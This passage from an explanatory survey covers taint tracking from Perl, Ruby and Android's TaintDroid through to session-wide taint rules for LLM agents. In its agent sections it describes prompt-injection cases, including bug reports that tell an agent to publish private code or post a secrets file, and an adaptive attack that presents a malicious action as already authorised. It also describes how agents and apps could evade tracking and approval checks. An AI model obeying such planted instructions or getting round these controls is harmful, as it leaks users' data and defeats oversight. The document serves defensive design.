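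So neither side knew how many programmers used taint mode. Counting its uses on CPAN would overstate how many depend on it, because so many tests include it out of habit. But the count would also leave out private applications like those of the readers who objected.

The option to build Perl without taint support appeared in a development version, Perl 5.35.11, in April 2022. Keenan (2022), in *Should we start adding '-Utaint_support' to CPANtesters configurations*, noted that Bowers was having to patch one CPAN package after another. A late objection followed within days, and the developers removed the question from the interactive set-up program. In September, Yves Orton explained that the underlying flags still worked. The changes to the set-up program were still awaiting a decision in March 2023. Meanwhile, Orton (2023), in *Config.pm*, let programs check whether their copy of Perl supported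 taint mode, and Cantrell (2023) added automatic tests of Perl without it.

Taint mode therefore survives in Perl and is available in a standard build. Version 5.38 added a built-in function, `is_tainted`, that replaces the empty-string trick for detecting taint. Perl's current build guide, *INSTALL*, estimates that leaving out taint support makes programs 5% to 10% faster, and it describes such a build as supported but not recommended. Contrary to Bowers' proposal, it calls the flag that makes `-T` an error the more secure choice and recommends the flag that silently ignores `-T` only to people who really know what they are doing.

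### Ruby's version

Ruby took the idea of taint checks from Perl, according to Yui Naruse's 2019 feature request *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust* (Feature 16131). Ruby marked objects from outside the program as tainted, and a global setting called `$SAFE` determined how strictly it treated them. Programmers were meant to check an object and then call its `untaint` method, but the method worked without a check. Perl's captures at least required a pattern match, though the pattern could accept anything.

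Naruse argued that people had used the feature in the age of CGI, but that nobody did any more and libraries usually didn't support it. To demonstrate this, he wrote a tiny web application with Rack, the standard interface between Ruby programs and web servers. The application reported whether the query string, the part of a web address that carries a visitor's input, was tainted. When he ran it under Ruby 2.6.3 and requested a page with `?foo=1` at the end of the address, it returned "false".

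A Ruby application could therefore turn on the checks, receive an attacker's text through Rack and pass it to a dangerous operation without an error. Even if every check at the sinks worked, the text would get through because it had not been marked as tainted at the source. A missing mark is hard to notice because the program runs normally.

Naruse added that `$SAFE` and the taint mechanism had themselves contained several vulnerabilities and took a lot of work to maintain. Other developers supported him. Hiroshi Shibata often saw tests of Ruby's package manager fail because of `$SAFE`. Benoit Daloze explained that whenever a program joined two strings, Ruby had to check both for taint marks. TruffleRuby, another implementation of the language, already did not let programs turn on `$SAFE`.

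In the same discussion, Jeremy Evans observed that programs often called `taint` and `untaint` just to make certain built-in functions accept an object, without caring what the methods did. Daniel DeLorme admitted to using the mark to remember which objects he had changed and still had to save.

Yukihiro Matsumoto, Ruby's creator, agreed to the removal and set a schedule. Ruby 2.7 would stop tracking taint but keep the taint methods, which would do nothing, so that old programs still ran. In 3.0 `$SAFE` would become an ordinary variable, and in 3.2 the methods would disappear. He added that it was "not a big issue", and the removal went ahead.

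### Cost, libraries and safer interfaces

The speed penalty explains why people who didn't use taint mode wanted it gone better than it explains why users gave it up. The often-repeated figure of 10% refers to two different things: Foswiki's developers measured their own program with taint mode on and off, whereas Bowers estimated how much Perl's support for the feature slows a program that never turns it on. Bugzilla's developers argued about the penalty without having measured it. Perl has kept taint mode despite the slowdown, and Ruby's developers gave disuse and maintenance as reasons to remove theirs before anyone mentioned speed.

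There is better evidence for poor library support. Hardison wanted to make taint mode compulsory in Bugzilla but dropped the plan because of Plack. Some libraries, like DateTime::TimeZone, stopped working under taint mode, which annoyed users but at least made the problem visible. Others, like Rack and Bugzilla's cache library, lost the taint mark or never set it, so programs ran with less protection than their authors supposed. Both problems probably grew as fewer people used taint mode, because library authors had less reason to test with it, and each untested library made it harder for the remaining users to keep it on.

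Safer interfaces removed much of the need for taint mode. A placeholder prevents SQL injection whether or not anyone has checked the input, so a programmer gains little by marking the value as tainted. Similarly, if a Perl script passes `system` the program and its arguments as a list, no shell reads them and a semicolon has no special meaning. Taint mode still blocks a tainted value in such a list, because Perl can't determine what the program will do with it.

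These interfaces protect only the places where programmers use them, as Buclin's example of the search code shows. Taint mode was most useful for finding the places where programmers had forgotten to use them. Language models have no equivalent of a placeholder, so this reason for abandoning taint mode doesn't apply to agents. Library support does matter for agents, because their data also passes through tools, caches and files that other people wrote.

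## TaintDroid: taint tracking in Android apps

TaintDroid is a modified version of Android that follows private data through apps and reports when the data leaves the phone. Its designers first described it at a conference in 2010. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) gives a longer account and reports a repeat of the original study of popular apps. Like Perl, TaintDroid marks individual values inside an interpreter, but it marks secrets and must work even when the programmer is dishonest. Its marks also stay on data that passes to another app or into a file, while Perl's last only as long as the program runs.

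In the 2012 survey *Dynamic Taint Tracking in Managed Runtimes*, Livshits traced the term "runtime tainting" to Perl's taint mode. Enck and colleagues cited Denning's 1976 paper on lattices and the 1977 paper by Denning and Denning. They wrote that their individual techniques weren't new, and that their contribution was to combine them into a system fast enough for a phone.

TaintDroid was designed to address a limitation of Android's permissions. A user could let a weather app read the phone's location, but couldn't tell whether the app then sent it only to the weather service or also to an advertiser.

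### Variables, native methods, messages and files

Programmers wrote Android apps in Java and compiled them to bytecode, simple instructions that a program called Dalvik interpreted. Each app ran in its own copy of Dalvik. TaintDroid changed Dalvik to store a 32-bit tag next to every variable. Each bit stood for one kind of private data, such as location or microphone input, so one tag could mark a value with several kinds.

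Dalvik updates the tags as it carries out each instruction. With τ(v) for the set of marks on v, the main rules are:

```
a = b           τ(a) ← τ(b)
a = 5           τ(a) ← no marks
a = b + c       τ(a) ← τ(b) ∪ τ(c)
array[i] = a    τ(array) ← τ(array) ∪ τ(a)
a = array[i]    τ(a) ← τ(array) ∪ τ(i)
```

The sign ∪ means that the result has every mark from either side. As in Perl, an ordinary assignment replaces the old tag. An array has only one tag for all its elements, and storing a value can add marks to that tag but never remove them. If an app puts a clean number at position 0 and a latitude at position 1, reading position 0 gives a number marked as location. Enck and colleagues accepted such false alarms to save memory, since the characters in a piece of text usually have the same tag.

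The last rule includes the tag of the position, i, because programs often use arrays as conversion tables. To change a letter to upper case, a program may use the letter as a position in a table of capitals. The table is clean, so if the rule ignored the position's tag, the capital would be clean too, and converting a secret to upper case would remove its tag.

**Native methods** are Android functions written in C or C++, which run outside the interpreter. TaintDroid sets the tags when these functions return, rather than following data inside them. The result of a simple function gets the tags of all its inputs, so the cosine of a tagged latitude is also tagged. For some other functions, the designers listed by hand which inputs affect which outputs. The rule for simple functions can tag too much, and it can miss data that a function stores in an object instead of returning.

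An app could also include its own native code, which the interpreter can't track, so TaintDroid blocks such code from loading. Fewer than 5% of the popular free apps that the designers scanned in mid-2010 included any.

Android apps exchange data in messages called parcels. TaintDroid originally kept one tag per parcel, so every value that the receiving app read from a parcel got all of that parcel's marks. This caused the worst false alarms, which involved the IMSI, a number that identifies a subscriber to the mobile network. The IMSI begins with codes for the country and the network, and Android uses those codes as settings when it sends other data. Once TaintDroid marked the IMSI, it treated everything in any parcel containing a country code as private, and the marks spread to unrelated data. Enck and colleagues had to stop marking the IMSI for their studies. They later added an option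 to tag individual bytes in a parcel, which is more precise but slower.

TaintDroid also keeps one tag for each file, which it updates when an app writes to the file and passes on to the data an app reads from it. If a file contains one marked line, everything an app reads from it is marked. An app's own settings file stays unmarked until the app writes private data to it, whereas Perl treats every file as untrusted.

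TaintDroid lets code add taint marks but has no command to remove them, because a hostile app would use such a command. TaintDroid therefore has no equivalent of Perl's untainting.

### A location reading on its way to an advertiser

In the 2010 study, several apps sent the phone's location to AdMob, an advertising company. TaintDroid follows a reading like this:

1. Android's location service gets the phone's coordinates. TaintDroid marks the latitude and longitude as location data.
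2. The service sends the coordinates to the app in a parcel. TaintDroid marks the parcel, and then every value that the app reads from it.
3. AdMob's code, which the developer has built into the app, turns the coordinates into text and adds them to a web address. The address also contains an identifier for the app's publisher. The location mark passes to the finished address because each step copies or combines marked data.
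4. The app passes the address to Android's network library. Just before the data leaves Dalvik for native code, TaintDroid checks the tag and records the app, the kind of data and the destination.
5. The request goes to AdMob.

TaintDroid reported flows of tainted data but did not block them, so a false alarm added a line to a log without breaking the app.

In this case, someone watching the network could have seen the coordinates in the web address. Four other apps sent location data to the analytics company Flurry in a binary format, which a search for coordinates would have missed. TaintDroid detected these transfers because it tracked the data from its source and didn't need to recognise it when it left the phone.

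### What the apps sent

For the 2010 study, Enck and colleagues started with 1,100 popular free apps, of which 358 had permission to use the internet and at least one of location, camera and microphone. They chose 30 of the 358 at random, used each app's features by hand, and recorded the phone's network traffic to check TaintDroid's reports.

Fifteen of the 30 apps sent location data to advertising or analytics servers without the user's consent. Only two of the fifteen showed a licence agreement when they first ran, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Nine apps sent the IMEI, a number that identifies the phone, and seven of those didn't disclose it. Two apps sent the phone number, the IMSI and the SIM card's serial number. One of these two sent its data every time the phone started, and first sent it right after installation, before the user had opened the app. Altogether, two-thirds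 of the apps handled private data in ways the researchers considered suspicious.

TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections, and 37 of them were clearly legitimate. They came from Google Maps, which has to send a location to fetch the right map. The flags were correct, because the connections did carry location data. But a rule that blocked every flagged connection would have stopped the maps from working.

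Enck and colleagues reported no false alarms after they stopped marking the IMSI. They could check this directly where the data was readable, but for binary messages they relied on circumstantial evidence, such as an app announcing a report to Flurry just after it received the location. They also acknowledged that TaintDroid may have missed some flows, which they couldn't check without the apps' source code.

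In September 2012 the researchers looked for newer versions of the same apps. Ten had disappeared from the market, and two of the other 20 crashed because they needed their own native code. Eight of the 15 apps that had sent locations to advertising or analytics servers were still available, and three of those eight still did so. The other five may have changed, or the researchers may not have triggered the behaviour again. Five apps that they hadn't previously seen misusing the IMEI now sent it without consent.

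One new report involved Astrid, a to-do list app, which sent address-book entries to an analytics company when a user put a contact's name in a task title. The researchers thought the developer probably hadn't intended this. TaintDroid can show that private data reached a server, but a person still has to judge why.

### The cost in speed

According to the abstract of the 2010 conference paper, also called *TaintDroid*, the system slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%. The 2014 figure was 32% because Android had since added a just-in-time compiler, which translates frequently used bytecode into faster machine code. Enck and colleagues added tracking instructions to the compiled code too. TaintDroid still ran much faster with the compiler than without it, but tracking made up a larger share of the remaining work.

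Users would have noticed much less:

| Task | Android | With TaintDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an app | 79 ms | 91 ms |
| Creating a contact | 275 ms | 309 ms |
| Reading a contact | 89 ms | 98 ms |
| Starting a phone call | 171 ms | 197 ms |
| Taking a picture | 2,913 ms | 2,938 ms |

Enck and colleagues suggested that apps spend most of their time waiting, and that much of the heavy work, such as drawing the screen, happens in native code that TaintDroid doesn't track. Messages between apps slowed down more. In a test that exchanged them as fast as possible, parcels with one item took about 35% longer and parcels with 100 items took 230% longer. Tagging individual bytes raised the worst-case slowdown to 475%.

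### What happened when AppFence blocked the data

Hornyack, Han and colleagues (2011), in *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, built AppFence on top of TaintDroid, which could protect private data in two ways. Exfiltration blocking used TaintDroid's tags to stop tagged data from leaving over the network. Shadowing gave the app false data, such as an empty contact list, a fixed location or a made-up device number, so it didn't need taint tracking.

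The researchers tested AppFence on 50 popular apps. They favoured apps that asked for many permissions and left out any that hadn't sent private data in an earlier test, so the results probably overstate how often blocking would break an ordinary app. For each app, they wrote a script that carried out the app's main tasks. The scripts averaged 24 commands, and the phone took a screenshot after every command. The researchers ran each script with and without AppFence and compared the screenshots side by side.

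They called an app "broken" if it crashed or couldn't do its main job, and "less functional" if it lost a secondary feature. The table shows the most serious effect on each of the 50 apps when AppFence protected all kinds of private data at once:

| Effect | False data | Marked data blocked to all servers | Marked data blocked to advertising and analytics servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 | 45 |
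| Advertisements missing | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Less functional | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Broken | 8 | 13 | 1 |

When AppFence blocked marked data from going to any server, 26% of the apps broke and another 20% lost features. Some apps sent the device number when they started and waited for a reply that never came. Others included it in the login request, so the user couldn't log in. The results were almost the same whether AppFence pretended to send the message or reported a network failure.

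Blocking only the advertising and analytics servers caused far less trouble, but a developer can easily get around it by sending the data to the app's own server and passing it to the advertiser from there. Enck and colleagues noted that TaintDroid can't follow data after it leaves the phone.

The better method depended on the data. Giving apps false device numbers didn't break any of them, although six games lost access to shared high scores, whereas blocking apps from sending the real number broke eight or nine. For contacts, blocking did less harm than supplying an empty list, because an app that can read the real list but not send it can still show the user the names.

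With the better method for each app, 33 of the 50 apps (66%) would have worked without side effects. That figure assumes that somebody knows which method to choose. The other 17 apps had features that required private data to leave the phone, such as searching for nearby shops, broadcasting the user's location or finding out which friends used the same app. More precise tracking wouldn't have helped these apps, because AppFence blocked a flow that the user wanted.

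### Copying a secret through a branch not taken

TaintDroid follows explicit flows and ignores implicit ones. If `y` is one secret bit, an app can copy it with a single test:

```
if y == 1: x = 1
else: x = 0
```

Both values of `x` are constants, so TaintDroid leaves `x` unmarked. An app can repeat the test for each bit of a phone number or a recording.

The obvious repair is to mark every variable that the program assigns inside a branch that depends on marked data. This would catch `x`, because one of the two assignments always runs. But it isn't enough. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008), in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, give an example that defeats the repaired tracker too. It depends on the same gap as Fenton's example in Denning's 1976 paper:

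```
1  x = 0; z = 0
2  if y == 1: x = 1
   else: z = 1
3  if x == 0: w = 0
4  if z == 0: w = 1
```

Only `y` is marked at the start. The repaired tracker then does the following:

| Line | If y is 0 | If y is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x and z are 0 and clean | x and z are 0 and clean |
| 2 | z becomes 1 and marked; x stays 0 and clean | x becomes 1 and marked; z stays 0 and clean |
| 3 | x is 0, so w becomes 0 | x is 1, so the program skips the assignment |
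| 4 | z is 1, so the program skips the assignment | z is 0, so w becomes 1 |

In both cases `w` ends up clean even though it equals `y`. The tracker marks one variable at line 2, but the program assigns `w` a constant after testing the other variable, which is clean. That variable carries information about `y` because the program did not change it.

To catch the copy, the tracker would have to mark both `x` and `z` after line 2, including the one set in the branch that didn't run, so it would have to analyse the skipped branch, as Denning proposed. This is easy for four lines, but Cavallaro and colleagues considered it intractable for ordinary compiled programs, in which an instruction may write to an address computed only at run time.

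### Why tracking implicit flows marks too much

Even a tracker that could analyze both branches would have trouble with benign programs, because they constantly test their input. Cavallaro and colleagues describe a program, such as a weather or stock-price display, that downloads data and saves it as `data.txt` or `data.jpg` depending on the format. Both names are written in the program's code, but the downloaded data determines which one the program uses, so a tracker that follows implicit flows marks the name as coming from the network. The same happens if a program checks that a download is valid before it opens a file, so adding a safety check can make a program look more suspicious.

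Suppose an app shows local news if it knows the user's location and national news otherwise. Everything the app assigns in either branch would get the location mark, including the fixed address of the national news page. Later tests on those values would spread the mark further. Some of these marks are strictly correct, because a request for national news does reveal that the app had no location. But this reveals very little, and the mark looks the same as one on the exact coordinates. Enck and colleagues expected that tracking implicit flows in existing apps would produce "rampant overtainting and false alerts".

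An honest programmer can deal with over-tainting by endorsing safe values or declaring that certain information may leave. Nobody can rely on such declarations when the programmer is the suspected attacker. Cavallaro and colleagues concluded that the only safe assumption is that anything an untrusted program writes may leak anything it has read. TaintDroid would then have to mark all of an app's output once the app had read the user's location. Such a rule applies to whole processes, much like the high-water mark on ADEPT-50, and makes TaintDroid's detailed tags useless. As a compromise, Hornyack and colleagues suggested that AppFence could run two trackers and block a message only if the less sensitive one marked it. Messages marked only by the more sensitive tracker would go to researchers for study.

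### Programs written to evade tracking

Two years before TaintDroid, Cavallaro and colleagues argued that taint tracking worked well on trusted software because an attacker who supplies only input can't add new routes for the data to take. If untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation by plain copying, the developer has probably made a mistake, and a tracker can find it. But someone who writes a malicious program also controls the code, so they can replace every plain copy with branches like the ones above.

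Besides implicit flows, they also argue that malicious code sharing memory with a trusted program can make that program leak data. In Lynx, a text-only web browser, they showed that an add-on could change the web address attached to each stored cookie, a small file that may keep a user logged in. When the user next visited the attacker's site, the browser would send the cookies there. The add-on never read a cookie, so a tracker that monitored only what the add-on read would not detect the attack.

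Another attack exploits the fact that a tracker has to update both the data and its tag. If two parts of a program write to the same place at almost the same moment, one part's data can end up with the other's clean tag. In an artificial test on one such tracker, the attack worked 60% to 80% of the time.

Some of their objections don't apply to TaintDroid. They were writing mainly about compiled Windows and Linux programs, which contain little information about where one variable ends and the next begins. Dalvik keeps variables separate, and TaintDroid stops apps from loading their own native code. But the objection about implicit flows still fully applies.

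Sarwar, Mehani and colleagues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Dynamic Taint Analysis*, tested the argument against TaintDroid. They wrote an app called ScrubDroid with twelve ways to remove a mark, which fall into three classes:

- **Control dependence:** the app rebuilds the secret from clean constants by testing the marked value.
- **Subversion of trusted code:** the app passes the secret through a system program that TaintDroid doesn't track, then reads it back. More than 40 programs on a standard phone could serve this purpose.
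- **Side channels:** the app stores the secret in something that TaintDroid doesn't treat as data, such as the length of a file, the time a task takes or the colour of a dot on the screen.

In each test, the app sent harmless data, then the phone's IMEI, then more harmless data by the same route. TaintDroid detected the IMEI when the app sent it openly or saved it to a file first, but not when the app used any of twelve methods to disguise it. Eleven of those methods took less than a third of a second, and the one based on timing took about a second. The quickest method for larger data sent a five-second sound recording in 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds without disguise.

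A later version of TaintDroid caught one of the twelve, which used a kind of memory buffer that the earlier version hadn't tagged. But it also raised a false alarm about harmless data that later passed through the same buffer. Sarwar and colleagues expected other repairs to cause false alarms too. They argued that more false alarms would be a nuisance in TaintDroid but would cause an unacceptable loss of features in systems such as AppFence that block data.

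Their tests show that an app can evade TaintDroid with a few lines of code, but they didn't measure how many real apps did so. The apps in the 2010 study mostly sent private data openly, presumably because nobody was checking. Enck and colleagues argued that code written to avoid tracking is itself a sign of malicious intent, and that another kind of analysis might detect it. Hornyack and colleagues added that a developer caught evading AppFence could no longer claim that users had consented. The risk of exposure may deter companies with a reputation to protect, but it would do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

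False data gives stronger protection against such an attacker, because an app can't leak a location it never received. Hornyack and colleagues therefore thought that shadowing might always be the safest defence against truly malicious apps, although it broke eight of the 50 apps they tested.

### After Dalvik

Enck and colleagues released TaintDroid for Android 2.1, 2.3, 4.1 and 4.3. Each release was a modified copy of Android that users had to install in place of the original. AppFence had to use Android 2.1 because TaintDroid didn't yet fully support the just-in-time compiler. Android later replaced its Dalvik runtime with ART, which runs apps mainly as compiled machine code. TaintDroid's rules were part of Dalvik, so they couldn't simply be moved to ART. A later patent, *Dynamic taint tracking on mobile devices*, calls the Dalvik-based versions of Android "legacy".

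Taint tracking had little commercial use even before that. In 2012, Livshits knew of only one recent example, in a security product called Fortify. He suspected this was partly because such systems were slow and hard to install.

Other researchers put the tracker outside Android. DroidScope, from 2012, runs Android in an emulator, a simulated phone, and tracks data from outside it. This lets it analyse attacks on the operating system itself, but it can't protect someone using a real phone, and malicious programs may hide their behaviour when they detect an emulator. Another approach, used by a Java system called Phosphor, adds the tracking instructions to the app's own code, which avoids building a new version of Android for every release.

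Researchers also tried to recover some of the implicit flows. One method follows them only when they carry a lot of information about the secret. Landon Cox, one of TaintDroid's designers, helped apply it to passwords on Android, but Enck and colleagues doubted that it would be practical for data such as locations. Another method marks an untainted value as tainted if it matches a secret, however the app copied it. This catches simple copies made through branches, but Cavallaro and colleagues had already described how a program could defeat matching in an earlier system for computers by encoding the secret before copying it, so that the values no longer match.

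## Agent rules that taint a whole session

TaintDroid could pass a mark from one variable to the next because Android's interpreter kept the variables separate. A language model reads its whole context as one stretch of text, so the harness can't determine which parts influenced a given output.

The simplest safe assumption is that untrusted text influences everything a model writes after reading it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes that once an attacker's text enters a model's context, the attacker can make the model write anything, an assumption the paper calls deliberately strong. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) similarly defines a model's state as contaminated at time t if the model read an untrusted source at or before t. Everything the model writes from then on is marked as contaminated, and only a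 procedure outside the model can clear the mark.

Tainting the whole session is the demotion rule of Biba's low-water mark with two integrity levels. The rule suits an agent better than it suited a UNIX program, because a program may never use a low-integrity file again after reading it, whereas the harness resends the supplier's page to the model at every step until something removes it from the context.

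### The supplier's page under the low-water mark

Suppose the user's request and the company's price file are high and web pages are low. Sending email from the user's account also requires a high session, because the message carries the user's authority. The task then runs like this:

| Step | Session's level afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the user's request | High | Succeeds |
| 2. Read the current price file | High | Succeeds |
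| 3. Fetch the supplier's page | Low | Succeeds and demotes the session |
| 4. Email the summary to the manager | Low | Fails |
| 5. Write the new prices to the file | Low | Fails |

At step 3, the agent loses the ability to finish the task. Reordering the steps or starting a new session would not prevent this self-revocation, because steps 4 and 5 both need the page.

Changing the order helps only when the low read is incidental. Suppose the new prices come from an internal spreadsheet, and halfway through the update the agent looks up one missing price on the web. The remaining writes fail, even though their figures came from the spreadsheet, and the price file is left half updated. The agent could have looked up the missing price last, but an agent that plans one step at a time may not notice that a price is missing until it reaches that entry.

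### Biba's rules applied to agents

Narisetty and colleagues explicitly compare their rules with Biba's. An agent's integrity level drops when its model reads untrusted data, and an agent at the lower level may not authorise a high-integrity action. They stress that both rules are needed, because the first records the contamination and the second blocks the action. They treat the system prompt and the user's direct input as high-integrity and everything else as low, including other agents' output and the agent's own stored memory.

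In their diagram, a session can regain integrity only through endorsement from a trusted channel. This adds an exception to the low-water mark, much as LOMAC did with its trusted programs.

Two other papers from 2026 cite Biba, but for his strict policy. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes his ban on reading down and writing up as the conceptual ancestor of one of its rules. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) also takes Biba to forbid reading down, so its planning model must never see untrusted content. This is hard for an agent that works from a screen, because the screen mixes the website's own buttons with text from strangers. Treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless, so the paper's system masks the parts that other users wrote.

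Narisetty and colleagues also warn that developers have tested defences outside the model mostly on fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. Defences inside the model once looked strong on such sets too, but attackers who knew how twelve of these defences worked later broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

They ran a small test of their own on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes the list and can extend it during the task. To get this model's permission, an adaptive attack described the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent. With it, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive one 2.6%. Progent also cut the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2%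 to 27.1%, and runs with it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The test used one small open model and one kind of adaptive attack. The attack's softer wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent doesn't track what the agent has read, so the result provides little evidence about session taint. An attacker who faces a session-wide rule would probably look for a source wrongly labelled as trusted, a harmful action that the demoted session is still allowed to take, or a user who will approve the request. Fixed attack sets rarely test any of these.

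### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler rule, to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

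If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must be supervised, through human approval of its actions or another reliable check. Meta says its rule was inspired by a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser and by Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The rule also resembles Biba's policy, but Meta doesn't mention him.

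The supplier task has all three properties, since the agent reads an outside page, uses the company's price file and sends email. The company could remove A by letting the agent read only pages from people it trusts, but a trusted supplier's page might still contain a stranger's text. Removing B would protect the price file but make the update impossible. That leaves restricting C by asking the user before the agent sends the email or changes the file.

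Unlike the low-water mark, which responds to what an agent has done, the rule counts what it is able to do, so an agent with a web browser has property A before it opens a page. Meta also allows a session to change its properties partway through. It can begin with web access and outside communication, then permanently give up communication before it opens internal systems. Any instruction it picked up on the web is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send private data out. Meta leaves out most details of how to do this safely.

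Meta doesn't claim that an agent with only two of the properties is harmless. An agent that follows the rule can still give its user false information from a web page, and a user may blindly confirm a warning.

### Properties that stick to the session

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, turn Meta's rule into a check that runs outside the agent. A trusted program called the issuer gives the agent short-lived permissions. Each permission can carry the property U (untrusted input), S (sensitive data) or X (an external or state-changing channel). The issuer adds these properties to a set for the session and refuses any permission that would put all three in the set.

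A property stays in the set after the permission that added it expires, because what the agent read is still in its context. The property is removed only when the harness discards that context. Subagents inherit the set. An agent also can't clear the set by requesting a new session, because the issuer creates one only when the owner starts a task.

This rule taints more sessions than the low-water mark would, because a session acquires S when it gets permission to read private code, even if it never opens a file.

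Permissions also use up a budget, at a rate that rises as the session approaches the forbidden combination:

```
φ = (how many of U, S and X the session has) / 3
s = 1 / (1 - φ)
cost per minute = s × (total power of the extra permissions)
```

The multiplier s is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With three it would be infinite, but the issuer refuses such requests before pricing them. For example, a coding agent that reads public bug reports already has U. If reading has power 1 and writing has power 3, permission to read a public repository's code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there adds X, so reading and writing together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Repeated requests raise the price further. Parkinson and colleagues want the agent to see these prices so that it asks for less and returns what it no longer needs, but they haven't tested whether agents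 respond.

Their evaluation is a short simulation with settings they chose to make the mechanism visible, and they say readers shouldn't treat it as an empirical result. In one case, a public bug report contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent starts requesting access to private repositories at minute 92. Four minutes later it asks to open a pull request (a proposed code change) in a public repository. The issuer refuses because the session already has U and S. The agent gets access to eight private repositories, but its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight. At minute 125 the agent tries to publish again. It no longer has access to any private code, but the session still has S, so the issuer refuses again. A rule based only on current permissions would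 have allowed this second request.

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the issuer controls every route by which the agent can act. If someone mislabels a tool that has an outside channel as having none, the code can leave through it. The properties also don't stay attached to data that the agent passes to an unrelated party.

Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule blocks some legitimate work. After a session has combined untrusted input with private data, it can't move private code to a public repository, even if the user wants it to. A new session doesn't help if it has to read the same material. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted procedure has to clean the material and hand it to a separate session.

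### Products that restrict an agent after it reads

A few products already reduce what an agent may do after it reads untrusted data, although their makers still describe the features as experimental or beta. One is Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, which includes a version of FIDES. The documentation from Microsoft describes an agent that sorts bug reports. It reads a public report containing a hidden instruction to post the contents of `.env`, a file of secrets, as a comment, and the session becomes untrusted:

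- The tool that writes files no longer works, because the developer has set it to refuse untrusted sessions.
- The tool that reads files still works, but reading `.env` also marks the session as private.
- The tool that posts comments then stops working too, because it accepts only public data.

The developer decides whether a forbidden call fails or produces a prompt that lets the user override the rule. A trial mode records the calls it would have blocked but lets them run, so that developers can count false alarms before enforcing the rules. Microsoft concedes that the marking can be too cautious, because one untrusted report affects the rest of the run unless someone explicitly drops it.

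By default, the framework tries to avoid tainting the whole session by using the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. The session-wide restriction matters most when a developer turns the pattern off or the agent requests the text itself.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that keeps a similar label for the whole context. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, it treats bug reports from public repositories as untrusted and content from private repositories as private and trusted. A session that has read both can't post publicly on its own, and the program shows the user a dialog when a call breaks the policy. Sessions that use only public repositories, or only private ones, can finish without interruption.

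These labels depend on where text is stored, not who wrote it. If an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the stranger's words become trusted. LOMAC had the same weakness when its logger wrote messages from low-integrity programs into a high-integrity file.

Archestra, which makes software for controlling agents' tool calls, gives each session a label for trust and another for audience (the people who may see its data). According to Archestra's *Guardrails*, the label "only gets stricter". In the documentation's example, an agent that has read an internal document can no longer publish a blog post. Archestra's *Dynamic Tools* calls a chat "tainted" once it has received untrusted data.

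Archestra offers a blocked agent several ways to continue. A person can approve the exact call, or a program can clean the data first, for example by removing secrets. The agent can also accept the stricter label and work within its limits, or it can give the risky read to a subagent that must reply in a strict format, so that the main session stays trusted.

The last method would let the supplier task finish. The subagent would read the page and return a list of part numbers and prices, and the main agent would update the file. But a false price for bolts can still fit the format. Perl's captures had the same limit, since a pattern could keep a shell command out of a host name but couldn't ensure that the host was the right one.

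Microsoft rejected falling levels for Windows partly because a demoted program might still have high-integrity files open. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a Cloudflare reference design rather than a finished product, proposes a solution for agents. When an agent asks for protected data, the harness holds back the reply until every component has applied the new restrictions and the network layer has closed or rechecked its open connections, so the agent never has both the data and its old permissions. If any component fails to confirm, the agent doesn't get the data.

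Under this design, an agent regains lost permissions only in a newly authorised task. Protected data moved into that task keeps its classification unless an authorised step lowers it. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless actions as well as malicious ones, and suggests using the refusals to improve the permissions for future tasks.

GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents automatically on a code repository, instead use an approach resembling Biba's strict integrity. According to GitHub, the developer sets a minimum integrity level, and a gateway removes any bug report or comment below that level before the model sees it. The agent keeps all its permissions, but it can't help with reports from people below the minimum.

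### Approval as endorsement

Many of these designs end by asking the user for approval. *PerMIT* (2026), which describes a system for protecting agents' memory, calls this approval an endorsement. The system requires the user to authorise the exact value that a sensitive action will use. Approving a single call is safer than LOMAC's exemption for trusted programs, which covered everything such a program wrote. The session also stays at low integrity afterwards, so the next sensitive call needs another approval.

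People may stop reading the prompts if they see too many. The only measurement in these sources, which Parkinson and colleagues cite from an unnamed vendor, is that users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. Most prompts presumably concern legitimate work, and a careful user would approve most of them too, so this figure doesn't show that people approve attacks. It would be more useful to know how many malicious requests people approve, and Parkinson and colleagues list that among the studies still to do. Microsoft states that human approval scales poorly and erodes vigilance, and Silverlock expects "reflexive clicking", but neither gives figures.

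Session taint can reduce the number of prompts, because an agent needs to ask the user only after it has read something untrusted. This helps agents that work mostly on internal files, but an agent that searches the web or opens email at the start of every task will be tainted almost from the beginning and will prompt its user nearly as often as before.

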